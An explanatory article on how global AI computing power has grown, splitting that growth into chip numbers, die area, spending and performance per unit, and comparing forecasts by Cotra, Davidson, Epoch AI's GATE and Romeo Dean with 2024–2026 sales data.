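# Growth in global AI computing power: more chips, better chips, and the assumptions behind the split

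## What is counted: chips, operations and dollars

AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Part of that growth comes from factories making more chips, and part from each chip computing more. Forecasters want to separate the two because they change at different speeds and have different limits. A new factory takes years to build, while a new chip design can follow the last one in little more than a year. Factory space and equipment limit how many chips manufacturers can make, while gains per chip are limited by how much more computing engineers can get out of a given area of silicon.

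### From wafer to data center

Companies such as Nvidia and Google first design a chip for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Google deployed the third and fourth generations of its own AI chip, the TPU, at intervals of 15 months.

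The designer then sends the files to a fab, a factory that makes wafers of chips. The fab for nearly all leading AI chips belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose N5 and N3 nodes come up often in this subject. Over hundreds of steps, its machines print the circuit layer by layer onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Each copy of the circuit on the disc is a die. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share that don't. AI dies are large. The die of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, covers a little over 800 square millimeters, so a wafer would hold fewer than 90 even with no waste at the edges. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the actual number of usable dies per wafer in the dozens.

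A logic die is of little use without fast memory next to it to supply data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one unit, and virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

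Here, "chip" means a finished package, however many dies it holds. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two. When the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that it had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, he was counting dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data treats the same shipments as three million chips.

Chips are sold about eight to ten weeks after their components go into them, and they start running later still. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. When sales grow quickly, this delay leaves a large gap between the chips sold and the chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running if installation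 takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two.

### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do each second. An H100's peak rating on its specification sheet is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but real workloads don't reach this speed.

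Compute production is the peak FLOP/s of all AI chips made in a year. The installed stock is the peak FLOP/s of all AI chips in use at a given moment. Neither is a number of operations, although people do speak of the "FLOP produced" in a year. Fabs produce chips, and the chips then carry out operations for as long as they run. To get from one to the other takes two more factors:

*operations from a year's chips = FLOP/s of the new chips × seconds in operation × utilization*

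Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful work. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes 40%. A million H100s have a combined peak of 10²¹ FLOP/s. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so at 40% utilization they perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year. Over five years, which is within the three to six that Epoch AI considers a likely lifespan, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁸.

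If lifespan and utilization stay constant, lifetime operations grow exactly as fast as compute production. A change in either one alters that growth rate. For example, if production grows 2.5-fold but the new chips last four years instead of five, lifetime operations only double. With the same production growth and a constant lifespan, a rise in utilization from 40% to 50% makes lifetime operations grow 3.1-fold.

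FLOP per dollar is ambiguous in the same way. An H100 at $25,000 supplies 4 × 10¹⁰ peak FLOP/s per dollar of its price. Over five years at 40% utilization, it supplies about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, excluding electricity costs. Both figures are called FLOP per dollar, and they grow at the same rate only under the same two conditions.

### Production and stock

Production is a flow and the stock is what has accumulated from it, so the two can grow at quite different rates. A small example, in arbitrary units and with no chips wearing out:

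| Year | Production | Growth in production | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0× | 4 | 4.0× |
| 3 | 6 | 2.0× | 10 | 2.5× |
| 4 | 6 | 1.0× | 16 | 1.6× |

In the third year, production doubles and the stock more than doubles, because most of the stock at the start of the year was new. In the fourth, production does not grow, but the stock still rises by 60%. The stock grows by the same factor as production only after production has grown by a constant factor for a long time.

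Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. Tripling means that the additions in 2025 were twice the stock at the end of 2024. Since they were also 2.7 times the additions in 2024, about 74% of the stock at the end of 2024 had arrived during that year. If additions had grown steadily at 2.7-fold a year, the share would have been 63%. A higher share would be expected after a surge in additions, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Some of the difference may instead come from gaps in the sales data, which start in 2022 for Nvidia but only in 2024 for Amazon and AMD and so make the early stock look smaller than it was.

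This also explains why some figures seem to conflict. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year is for total capacity since 2022, a stock measured over a period that includes the surge. You's 2.5-fold is for quarterly sales since 2024, a flow measured over a period that mostly excludes it. By late 2026 the two kinds of figure were closer. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

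Epoch AI's totals include chips that have worn out or become too costly to run. This hardly matters at present because production is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the last two years account for 84% of all the computing power ever made. If production levelled off, retirements would begin to matter and would eventually stop the stock from growing.

### Which chips count

The usual unit for adding up different AI chips, such as the A100, the TPU and the Blackwell, is the H100-equivalent (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, converts chips to H100e by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Dean instead converts using "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the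 number of bits in each number, or about 15,800 for the H100. The two methods usually agree because a chip tends to work twice as fast on numbers half as long.

The total also needs a lower limit, or it would include every laptop. Dean counts a chip as AI-relevant if its total processing performance is at least 4,000 and its performance density, the same quantity per square millimeter of die, is at least 4. The H100's density is 19.4. The limit is just below Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2021, and Dean describes it as including anything at least a quarter as efficient as the H100. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, use features to judge chips that aren't already in their hardware dataset. They look for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication and for high-bandwidth or similarly fast memory, and they require that someone has trained a notable AI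 model on the chip.

Where the threshold is set has little effect on total computing power in H100e, but a large effect on the number of chips. Nvidia's H20, a weakened version of the H100 for the Chinese market, is equivalent to 0.15 H100e in Epoch AI's data. That implies a total processing performance of about 2,400, well under Dean's threshold. Epoch AI includes the H20 and estimates that about 960,000 were sold in 2024, compared with 2.7 million H100s and H200s. Adding the H20s to these raises the number of chips by 36% but their computing power by only 5%, which lowers the average performance per chip.

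### Three ways to write the same total

Forecasters write compute production as a product in three ways.

- Count split: number of chips × average FLOP/s per chip
- Area split: total die area × FLOP/s per unit of area
- Spending split: spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar

Pilz and colleagues use the count split for the world's leading AI supercomputers. In these systems, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. Dean's forecast for global production uses the area split.

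Growth factors multiply, so for the supercomputers, 60% more chips and 60% more performance per chip make about 150% more computing power, not 120%. The logarithms of growth factors add. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, and twice that is 0.94, the logarithm of 2.56. So when someone attributes "half the growth" to more chips, they normally mean half of the logarithm. Dividing the growth factor for computing power by the one for the number of chips gives the growth in performance per chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments of Google's TPU by Broadcom, its supplier, rose about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their computing power doubled, so the average chip must have become about 1.2 times as powerful.

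Nvidia's 2023 sales illustrate all three splits with one set of chips. Between the first quarter and the last, customers moved from the A100 to the H100. By Epoch AI's estimates, the combined computing power of these two chips and their Chinese versions grew from about 92,000 to 450,000 H100e, a factor of 4.9.

| Split | Growth in quantity | Growth in performance per unit | Quantity's share of logarithmic growth |
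|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3.1× (chips) | 1.6× (per chip) | 70% |
| Area | 3.0× (die area) | 1.6× (per unit of area) | 70% |
| Spending | 4.3× (dollars) | 1.15× (per dollar) | 91% |

The count and area splits agree because the two chips' dies are almost the same size. The spending split differs because an H100 costs about twice as much as an A100, so spending rose with both the number of chips and their average price. The spending split is also the least certain of the three. It uses a single price for each type of chip, with the H100 at $25,000. Using the average H100 price of about $30,700 that Epoch AI estimates elsewhere for 2023 would reduce the gain per dollar from 1.15 to 1.07. The chip numbers also depend on prices, because Epoch AI calculates them by dividing Nvidia's revenue by an estimated price per chip.

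All three rows are correct, in the sense that each pair of factors multiplies to 4.9. This is true by definition, because the second factor is the total divided by the first, so it doesn't show that either factor caused the growth. Compute production also equals the number of bicycles in Taiwan times FLOP/s per bicycle, but nobody would conclude from this that bicycles caused part of the growth.

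Treating the factors as separate causes assumes that computing power would have grown 3.1-fold if Nvidia had sold 3.1 times as many chips without improving them, and that the better design would have contributed its factor of 1.6 at any sales volume. These assumptions can be false even when the arithmetic is correct. If a designer started putting two dies in each package instead of one, and the fabs made the same number of dies as before, the number of chips would halve, the FLOP/s per chip would double, and total computing power would stay the same. The count split would show lower volume and better technology, while the area split would show no change. Dean excludes the effect of larger dies from the measure of chip efficiency for this reason.

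Prices can mislead in a similar way. If buyers bid up the price of the same chips by a fifth, spending rises by a fifth and FLOP/s per dollar falls by a sixth, but the number of chips produced does not change.

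## Splitting growth into spending and FLOP per dollar

Forecasters adopted the spending split to estimate when someone could afford enough computing power to train a given AI system. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, did this for AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Cotra guessed how many operations training such a system would take, then forecast how many a single organization could buy. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a guide to the hardware side of the report, breaks this forecast into three factors that multiply together: the price of computation, spending on the largest training run (the computation that creates a model), and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations.

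### Two separate trends in Bio Anchors

Cotra extrapolated FLOP per dollar and spending separately. FLOP per dollar, here the number of operations a dollar buys, doubles every 2.5 years and then levels off, for a total gain of about a million-fold by 2100. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. After that it grows only as fast as GDP, at about 3% a year. Cotra chose the cap by comparing it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which took around 0.5% of US GDP for four years.

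With these numbers, spending initially adds 0.5 doublings a year and FLOP per dollar adds 0.4, so spending accounts for 56% of the logarithmic growth. Spending takes about 15 years to grow from $1 billion to the cap of 1% of US GDP, roughly $200 billion. After that, spending adds only 0.04 doublings a year, and FLOP per dollar accounts for 90% of the growth.

Neither trend forecasts how many chips factories will make. One company can spend more on a training run by buying a larger share of existing chips. FLOP per dollar also depends on more than chip quality. As *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes it, Cotra's case for a roughly 144-fold gain over about 20 years is that chips could get both better and cheaper. They could get cheaper if designs stopped improving, because companies would then spread the cost of each design over more years of sales, and competition would push prices down.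 Buyers could also keep each chip for longer before it became obsolete, and get more operations for the same purchase price.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced Cotra's fixed trends with a model in which research spending drives FLOP per dollar. Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. The Full Takeoff Model starts from this product:

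*effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP*

Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten. Since the logarithms of the factors add, so do their growth rates:

*g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent on FLOP)*

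Here *g* is a continuously compounded rate, so 22% means growth by a factor of e^0.22, or 1.25, in a year. Small rates are close to ordinary annual growth rates, but a rate of 85% means growth by a factor of 2.3 rather than 1.85.

Software doesn't affect compute production, which counts operations regardless of what they achieve. The last factor, dollars spent on the largest run, equals global spending on FLOP times the fraction that goes to that run. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the central guess is that this fraction grows at about 75% a year until it reaches its limit, while global spending grows at 22%. Spending on the largest run therefore grows at 97% a year at first and 22% later, and only the 22% growth in global spending is related to making more chips.

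#### Why global spending doubles every three years or so

The 22% applies after what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments and large companies recognize that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. From then on, the limit on growth is how quickly the world can make chips, not how much anyone will pay. Davidson looked at three kinds of evidence to estimate how fast production could then grow.

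- Semiconductor revenue grew at 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and at 18% from 2018 to 2020. Davidson gives this little weight because weak demand held it back. TSMC's revenue, which grew at 14% from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% from 2019 to 2021, is a better guide, since one company can outgrow its market by taking customers from rivals.
- A fab takes between two and five years to build. If the number of fabs doubles in that time, it grows at 14% to 35% a year. Davidson considers this assumption aggressive.
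- Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year. Much of that growth came from refitting existing factories, which chipmakers can't do for the most advanced chips.

From these figures, Davidson estimated ranges of 15–30% for TSMC, 20–30% for munitions and 10–25% for fabs, and averaged their midpoints to get 22%. A true figure below 10% or above 40% would be surprising. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes its numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

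The evidence also mixes physical quantities, such as fabs and shells, with revenue, which rises with prices as well as output. Davidson deals with this by defining global dollars spent on FLOP as something like the number of chips, and FLOP per dollar as FLOP per chip. These definitions exclude any rise in the price of a given chip after wake-up, so the model's spending term tracks the number of chips rather than actual spending.

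#### How research raises FLOP per dollar

For FLOP per dollar, Davidson uses a standard economic model of research in which each doubling of cumulative R&D spending produces a fixed number of doublings in the result. If that number is *r*, then:

*g(FLOP per dollar) = r × g(cumulative hardware R&D)*

To estimate *r*, Davidson divided past growth in FLOP per dollar by past growth in cumulative semiconductor R&D, after adjusting for inflation. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives four results:

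| Period | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in cumulative R&D | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 (whole period) | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs only) | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson used the GPU figure, an *r* of 5.2, which means that each doubling of cumulative R&D yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, or a 32-fold gain. To double cumulative R&D, the industry has to spend as much on research as it has in its entire history. At that rate, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before. The model also lowers *r* toward zero as chips approach physical limits.

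Davidson guesses that annual R&D spending would grow at 17% a year after wake-up, based on the past growth of chip R&D and other research fields and on the expansion of US defense and space research after the Second World War. If cumulative spending grew at 17% too, FLOP per dollar would grow at 5 × 17% = 85%, doubling about every ten months. (The full report uses 5.2 and gets 88%.)

Cumulative spending takes a long time to reach that rate, however, because it includes everything already spent. Suppose annual R&D spending has grown at 5% for many years. Past spending then adds up to 20 times the current annual rate. If annual spending now switches to 17% growth, the total responds like this:

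| Years after the switch | Annual R&D | Cumulative R&D | Growth in cumulative R&D | Growth in FLOP per dollar (*r* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 28 | 8% | 42% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 46 | 12% | 59% |
| 20 | 30 | 190 | 16% | 79% |

In this simplified version, growth in cumulative spending passes 10% after about seven years, compared with about eight in Davidson's own calculation. FLOP per dollar therefore still doubles only about every three years at first, and its growth speeds up gradually. If annual R&D spending doubled overnight, growth in the cumulative total would rise immediately from 5% to 10%. Davidson finds a spending jump of this size plausible but doubts that the field could use so much new money productively.

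Three other factors slow growth in the model. New research takes time to reach leading chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade fabs or build new ones first. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, so ten of them achieve less than ten times as much as one. And spending eventually stops rising as a share of the economy. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, global spending on FLOP can reach 10% of world output, then about $10 trillion a year. Davidson started from the 60% of GDP that goes to wages, since AI might take over the role of human workers, and reduced it to allow for other costs. The cap on hardware R&D is 3% of world output in the full report and 1% in the published summary.

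The value of *r* matters more than any of these details, and it depends heavily on which R&D is counted. Davidson used all semiconductor R&D, about $70 billion a year, while R&D on AI chips was perhaps a few billion. AI chip R&D has probably grown faster, which would make *r* smaller. Nvidia's R&D, for example, grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If that were the relevant input, 28% growth in FLOP per dollar would imply an *r* of 2, and 17% growth in R&D would eventually raise FLOP per dollar by 34% a year instead of 88%. Davidson suggests that AI chip R&D probably matters more in the short run, when designers can still adapt existing nodes to AI, and that all semiconductor R&D matters more in the long run, when progress needs new kinds of hardware.

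Another problem is that Davidson fitted *r* to FLOP per dollar but uses it for FLOP per chip, and the two grow at different rates when chip prices change. If the average GPU had become 5% more expensive each year, for instance, FLOP per chip would have grown at 33% instead of 28%, and *r* would be 6.1.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes the same two factors in a model of the whole economy. Its hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform. For an H100 at $30,000, *H* is about 10¹⁸. Unlike lifetime operations per dollar, *H* doesn't depend on how long a chip lasts.

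Research raises *H* according to this equation, in which *R* is annual hardware R&D spending and θ, λ and φ are constants:

*g(H) = θ × R^λ ÷ H^φ*

Davidson's rule is a special case of the GATE equation. Under the rule, *H* is proportional to cumulative R&D raised to the power *r*, so its growth rate is *r* times annual R&D divided by cumulative R&D. Since cumulative R&D is proportional to *H* raised to the power 1/*r*, this is the GATE equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1/*r*. An *r* of 5.2 corresponds to a φ of 0.19. *H* also responds slowly to new research money in the GATE equation, because a high *H* already reflects all past research.

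To represent physical limits, *GATE* multiplies this growth rate by the fraction of the distance to maximum efficiency that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best possible hardware were a million times as efficient as the starting hardware, growth would fall to half its unconstrained rate after a thousandfold gain.

The larger change is in how spending turns into computing power. In Davidson's model, twice the spending means twice the chips. In GATE, faster expansion costs more per chip, because fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and the supply chain needs specialized equipment that is hard to produce in larger numbers. The equation is:

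*total spending = Q ÷ (χaH) × [(1 + aN/Q)^χ − 1]*

*Q* is the existing stock of computing power and *N* is the amount added in a year. The constant *a* sets how strongly expansion raises costs, and χ sets how steeply they rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. Without these extra costs, adding *N* would cost *N*/*H*.

If *a* = 1 and χ = 3, for example, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times as much as it would without the extra costs, and adding the whole stock again costs 2.3 times as much. Doubling the yearly addition from half the stock to all of it therefore takes almost three times the spending. FLOP per dollar, calculated as new computing power divided by spending, would fall by about a third, even though the chips were as good as before.

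This only happens when the pace of expansion changes. If the stock grows at a steady rate, the amount added each year stays the same fraction of the stock, and the extra cost per unit stays the same too. That extra cost makes computing power more expensive but doesn't affect growth rates, so the simple split between spending and *H* works. The split is most misleading during a boom, which is when forecasters most want to use it.

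Two other features of *GATE* affect the stock more than production. Better hardware applies only to newly bought chips, while better software improves every chip already running. *GATE* also assumes that chips lose 30% of their computing power a year through wear and obsolescence. A sudden rise in *H* would therefore raise the next year's production in full but the stock only gradually.

Davidson guesses how quickly spending will grow before and after wake-up, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. This ties spending to the benefits of AI, but because the planner sells nothing and earns no profit, GATE can't show how chip companies would set prices or how much of their revenue they would reinvest in research.

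### How the old numbers compare with growth since

The parameter values from 2020 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, John Crox compared them with Epoch AI's data. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and FLOP per dollar. Their biggest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when it was closer to 3-fold. With algorithmic progress divided out, their forecasts imply that the computing power used for the largest training runs would grow about 2.8-fold a year, but it actually grew 3.6-fold. Part of the gap comes from training runs getting longer, which neither forecaster had included.

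That is a good result for forecasts made so early, but it concerns the budgets of a few AI developers, so we can infer little from it about how many chips the world would make. The closest comparison for global production is with Davidson's rates just after wake-up, which are 22% for spending and about 23% for FLOP per dollar. Together they make 45%, or 1.6-fold growth a year. You's estimate that AI chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 is equivalent to 92%, twice as high.

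Davidson's 22% was for the world's chip production, and AI chips can grow faster than that by taking over capacity from other chips, so chip factories need not have expanded twice as fast as he thought possible. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives this shift in capacity as the likely reason the AI chip market was already growing at about 30%. At the time, AI chips brought in about $20 billion of the semiconductor industry's $550 billion in revenue, or less than 4%. By around the end of 2025, their share of revenue was roughly half, according to Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook*, although they made up less than 0.2% of the chips sold.

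AI chips' share of the industry's revenue can therefore at most double again. Their share of its factory space could grow by much more, because AI chips sell for far more than most other chips. We can't tell from revenue alone which share better indicates how much room for growth is left.

### What the split assumes

Spending times FLOP per dollar always gives the correct total FLOP if both factors come from the same data. But interpreting spending as "more fabs and chips" and FLOP per dollar as "better designs and nodes" requires several more assumptions.

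- The price of a given chip stays constant, so that spending can't rise through bidding by buyers or wider profit margins.
- A dollar spent on chips pays for a constant amount of manufacturing. New chips may use more expensive wafers, more HBM or more dies per package, and spending then grows faster than the number of wafers or chips, even at constant profit margins.
- Spending covers the same things every year. Large AI systems also need networking, cooling, power equipment and staff. If networking takes a growing share of the budget, spending on the whole system will overstate the growth in chips.
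- Manufacturers make more AI chips by adding capacity. If they switch existing fabs from phone chips to AI chips, production of AI chips rises although there are no more fabs than before.
- Gains in FLOP per dollar come from research on designs and nodes. Cotra's cheaper chips break this premise, since their price falls when designs stay the same for longer. So do savings from making chips in larger numbers.
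- The number format, the utilization and the lifetime of a chip don't change. Davidson's older data meet the last condition by assuming that every chip lasts two years.
- Money, chips and research results fall in the same period. Buyers may pay for chips long before they receive them, and research may take years to reach a product.
- Growth in one factor doesn't cause growth in the other. Chip sales pay for research, so this is doubtful from the start. A reader's reply to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points to a further link: the cost of a fab doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. Some of the past gain in FLOP per dollar may therefore have depended on ever larger investments in each fab, and would slow down if those investments did.

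A false premise causes the largest error when the two factors come from different sources. Suppose the price of each chip rises by 10% a year, but a forecaster assumes it stays constant. If they measure both factors in the same dollars, they will overstate the growth in the number of chips and understate the improvement in each one, but the errors cancel and the total is correct. If they take spending from company revenue and performance per chip from specification sheets, the errors don't cancel, and after five years their forecast of total computing power will be about 60% too high.

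## Splitting growth into chip area and performance per unit of area

The area split takes prices out of the calculation, because it measures silicon instead of spending.

Romeo Dean, who specializes in chip production at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used this split in April 2025. Dean estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. That rate combines 1.35-fold annual growth in performance per unit of area, which Dean calls chip efficiency, with 1.65-fold annual growth in the chip area produced.

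| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area produced (millions of H100-sized dies) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Average performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Compute production (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Production equals chip area times performance per unit of area, with some rounding. In 2024, a chip area equal to 5.5 million H100 dies, at 0.9 times the H100's performance per unit of area, gives about 5 million H100e. In 2027, an area equal to 25 million H100 dies, at 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, gives 60 million H100e.

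Between those years, chip area grows 4.5-fold and performance per unit of area grows 2.7-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.51 and 0.98, so area accounts for 61% of the logarithmic growth. The same calculation with the annual rates of 1.65 and 1.35 gives 63%. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from Dean's extra allowance for AI-designed chips in 2027.

### From the H100 to Rubin

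The 1.35-fold trend comes from Epoch AI's data on past chips. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans by comparing the H100, the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Dean expected Rubin to be the standard AI chip about three years after the H100 and projected that it would run at 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, six times the H100's speed.

Measured in logarithms, about half of that gain per chip comes from larger die area. Blackwell has two dies where the H100 has one, and Dean expected Rubin's total die area to be 1.2 times Blackwell's, or 2.4 times the H100's. Dividing the 6-fold gain by 2.4 leaves a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area, or 1.36-fold a year over three years.

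| Chip | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Die area (H100 = 1) | Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Rubin (projected) | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Performance per unit of area improves unevenly. It rises only 25% from the H100 to the B200, which both use TSMC's N5 family of nodes, and then doubles with Rubin, which moves to N3. Dean attributes a factor of 1.7 to the new node and 1.1 to miscellaneous improvements.

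Those two factors multiply to 1.87 rather than 2. Together with the larger die, they make Rubin 2.24 times as fast as the B200, while Dean projected 2.4 times. The discrepancy matters little, since using the lower figure reduces annual growth in performance per unit of area only from 1.36-fold to 1.33-fold.

The allowance for AI-designed chips applies only to 2027. With growth of 1.35-fold a year, the average chip that year would reach 2.2 times the H100's performance per unit of area. Dean raised this to 2.4 because AI companies in the scenario have by then automated some chip design and produce many chips specialized for inference (running finished models). The adjustment adds about 5 million H100e to what would otherwise be 55 million. Dean kept it small, reasoning that further gains keep getting harder and that the automated researchers would mostly work on other things. The rest of the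 production forecast is largely independent of the AI 2027 scenario, so a reader who doubts the scenario can remove this allowance and keep the rest.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

For the area produced, Dean estimated how fast each of three inputs could grow and took the slowest.

Wafers looked plentiful. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and those production lines reportedly ran at as little as 70% of capacity at times. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year and TSMC didn't expand the lines, AI chips would need no more than about 40% of their capacity by 2027. TSMC was in fact expanding them by around 15% a year.

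Packaging and memory were in tighter supply. TSMC's CoWoS capacity had grown 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and the company planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double its capacity each year. HBM producers had expanded their lines 2.5-fold in 2024. SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6-fold a year, and Dean again assumed a doubling.

Dean then divided both rates by 1.2 because the products were getting harder to make. Newer packaging may stack dies, which lowers yields and forces TSMC to change its production lines. HBM was moving from stacks of 8 memory dies to stacks of 12 and then 16. Two divided by 1.2 is 1.67, which Dean rounded to 1.65.

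The estimate is less exact than the identical results for packaging and memory suggest. The doubling and the discount are both judgments, and they nearly cancel, so the final rate is close to the 1.6 that TSMC and SK Hynix had projected.

Dean expected wafers to become the limit after 2027 and growth in chip area to slow from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. If performance per unit of area kept growing 1.35-fold a year, compute production would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and area would account for 43% of the logarithmic growth, less than performance per unit of area.

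### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

Dean's starting point of 5 million H100e in 2024, with 60% from Nvidia, was accurate. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to about 5.3 million, with 63% from Nvidia.

Growth in 2025 was faster than Dean forecast. The same estimates add up to 9.7 million H100e for the first three quarters, and Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip shipments by company, implies about 4.5 million for the fourth. That makes roughly 14 million for the year, almost 30% above the forecast of 11 million. The total was about 2.7 times that of 2024, while Dean expected 2.2 times. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips typically extend 1.5-fold in either direction, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

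Dean's forecast of the stock looks more accurate than the forecast of production. Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts cumulative sales by then at about 20 million. But Dean started from a higher stock, 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply a little under 7 million. The higher starting point offset part of Dean's underestimate of growth. Some of the difference between the starting figures may come from older chips that Epoch AI's data leave out.

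Nvidia's sales help show which factor grew faster than expected. The table below counts each H100, H200 and H20 as one H100-sized die and each Blackwell chip as two. It uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for the last quarter of 2025, where it uses Voronoi's figure and treats all of Nvidia's shipments as Blackwell. The last column leaves out the H20, the weakened chip for China, because it falls below Dean's threshold for an AI-relevant chip.

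| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | Dean's forecast, all AI chips | Nvidia, with the H20 | Nvidia, without the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.3× |
| Performance per unit of area | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Compute production | 2.2× | 2.7× | 2.8× |

Either way, area grew faster than Dean expected. Including the H20, Nvidia alone sold the equivalent of about 7.7 million H100-sized dies in 2025, while Dean had forecast 9 million for the whole industry that year.

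The H20 lowers average performance per unit of area as well as per chip. In 2024 it made up 24% of the die area Nvidia sold but only 4% of the computing power. US export restrictions cut its sales sharply in 2025, and Nvidia's average rose. About half of the logarithmic gain in the middle column comes from selling fewer H20s, not from better technology. Without the H20, the gain is smaller than Dean forecast, as one would expect in a year when Nvidia's customers were moving between two chip generations made on the same family of process nodes.

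Spending on wafers also suggests that total chip area grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used $3.1 billion worth of logic wafers in 2024 and $7.0 billion worth in 2025. The estimates use a fixed price for each node, so the 2.3-fold increase comes mostly from using more wafers.

Nvidia had not sold all the chips made from those wafers. Export restrictions left it with 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s in early 2025, and it reportedly held another 700,000 H200s at the end of the year. Adding both to its 2025 sales raises its growth in chip area, with the H20 included, from 1.9-fold to about 2.2-fold, close to the figure for wafers.

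Dean was right that wafers would not be the limit yet. The four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI.

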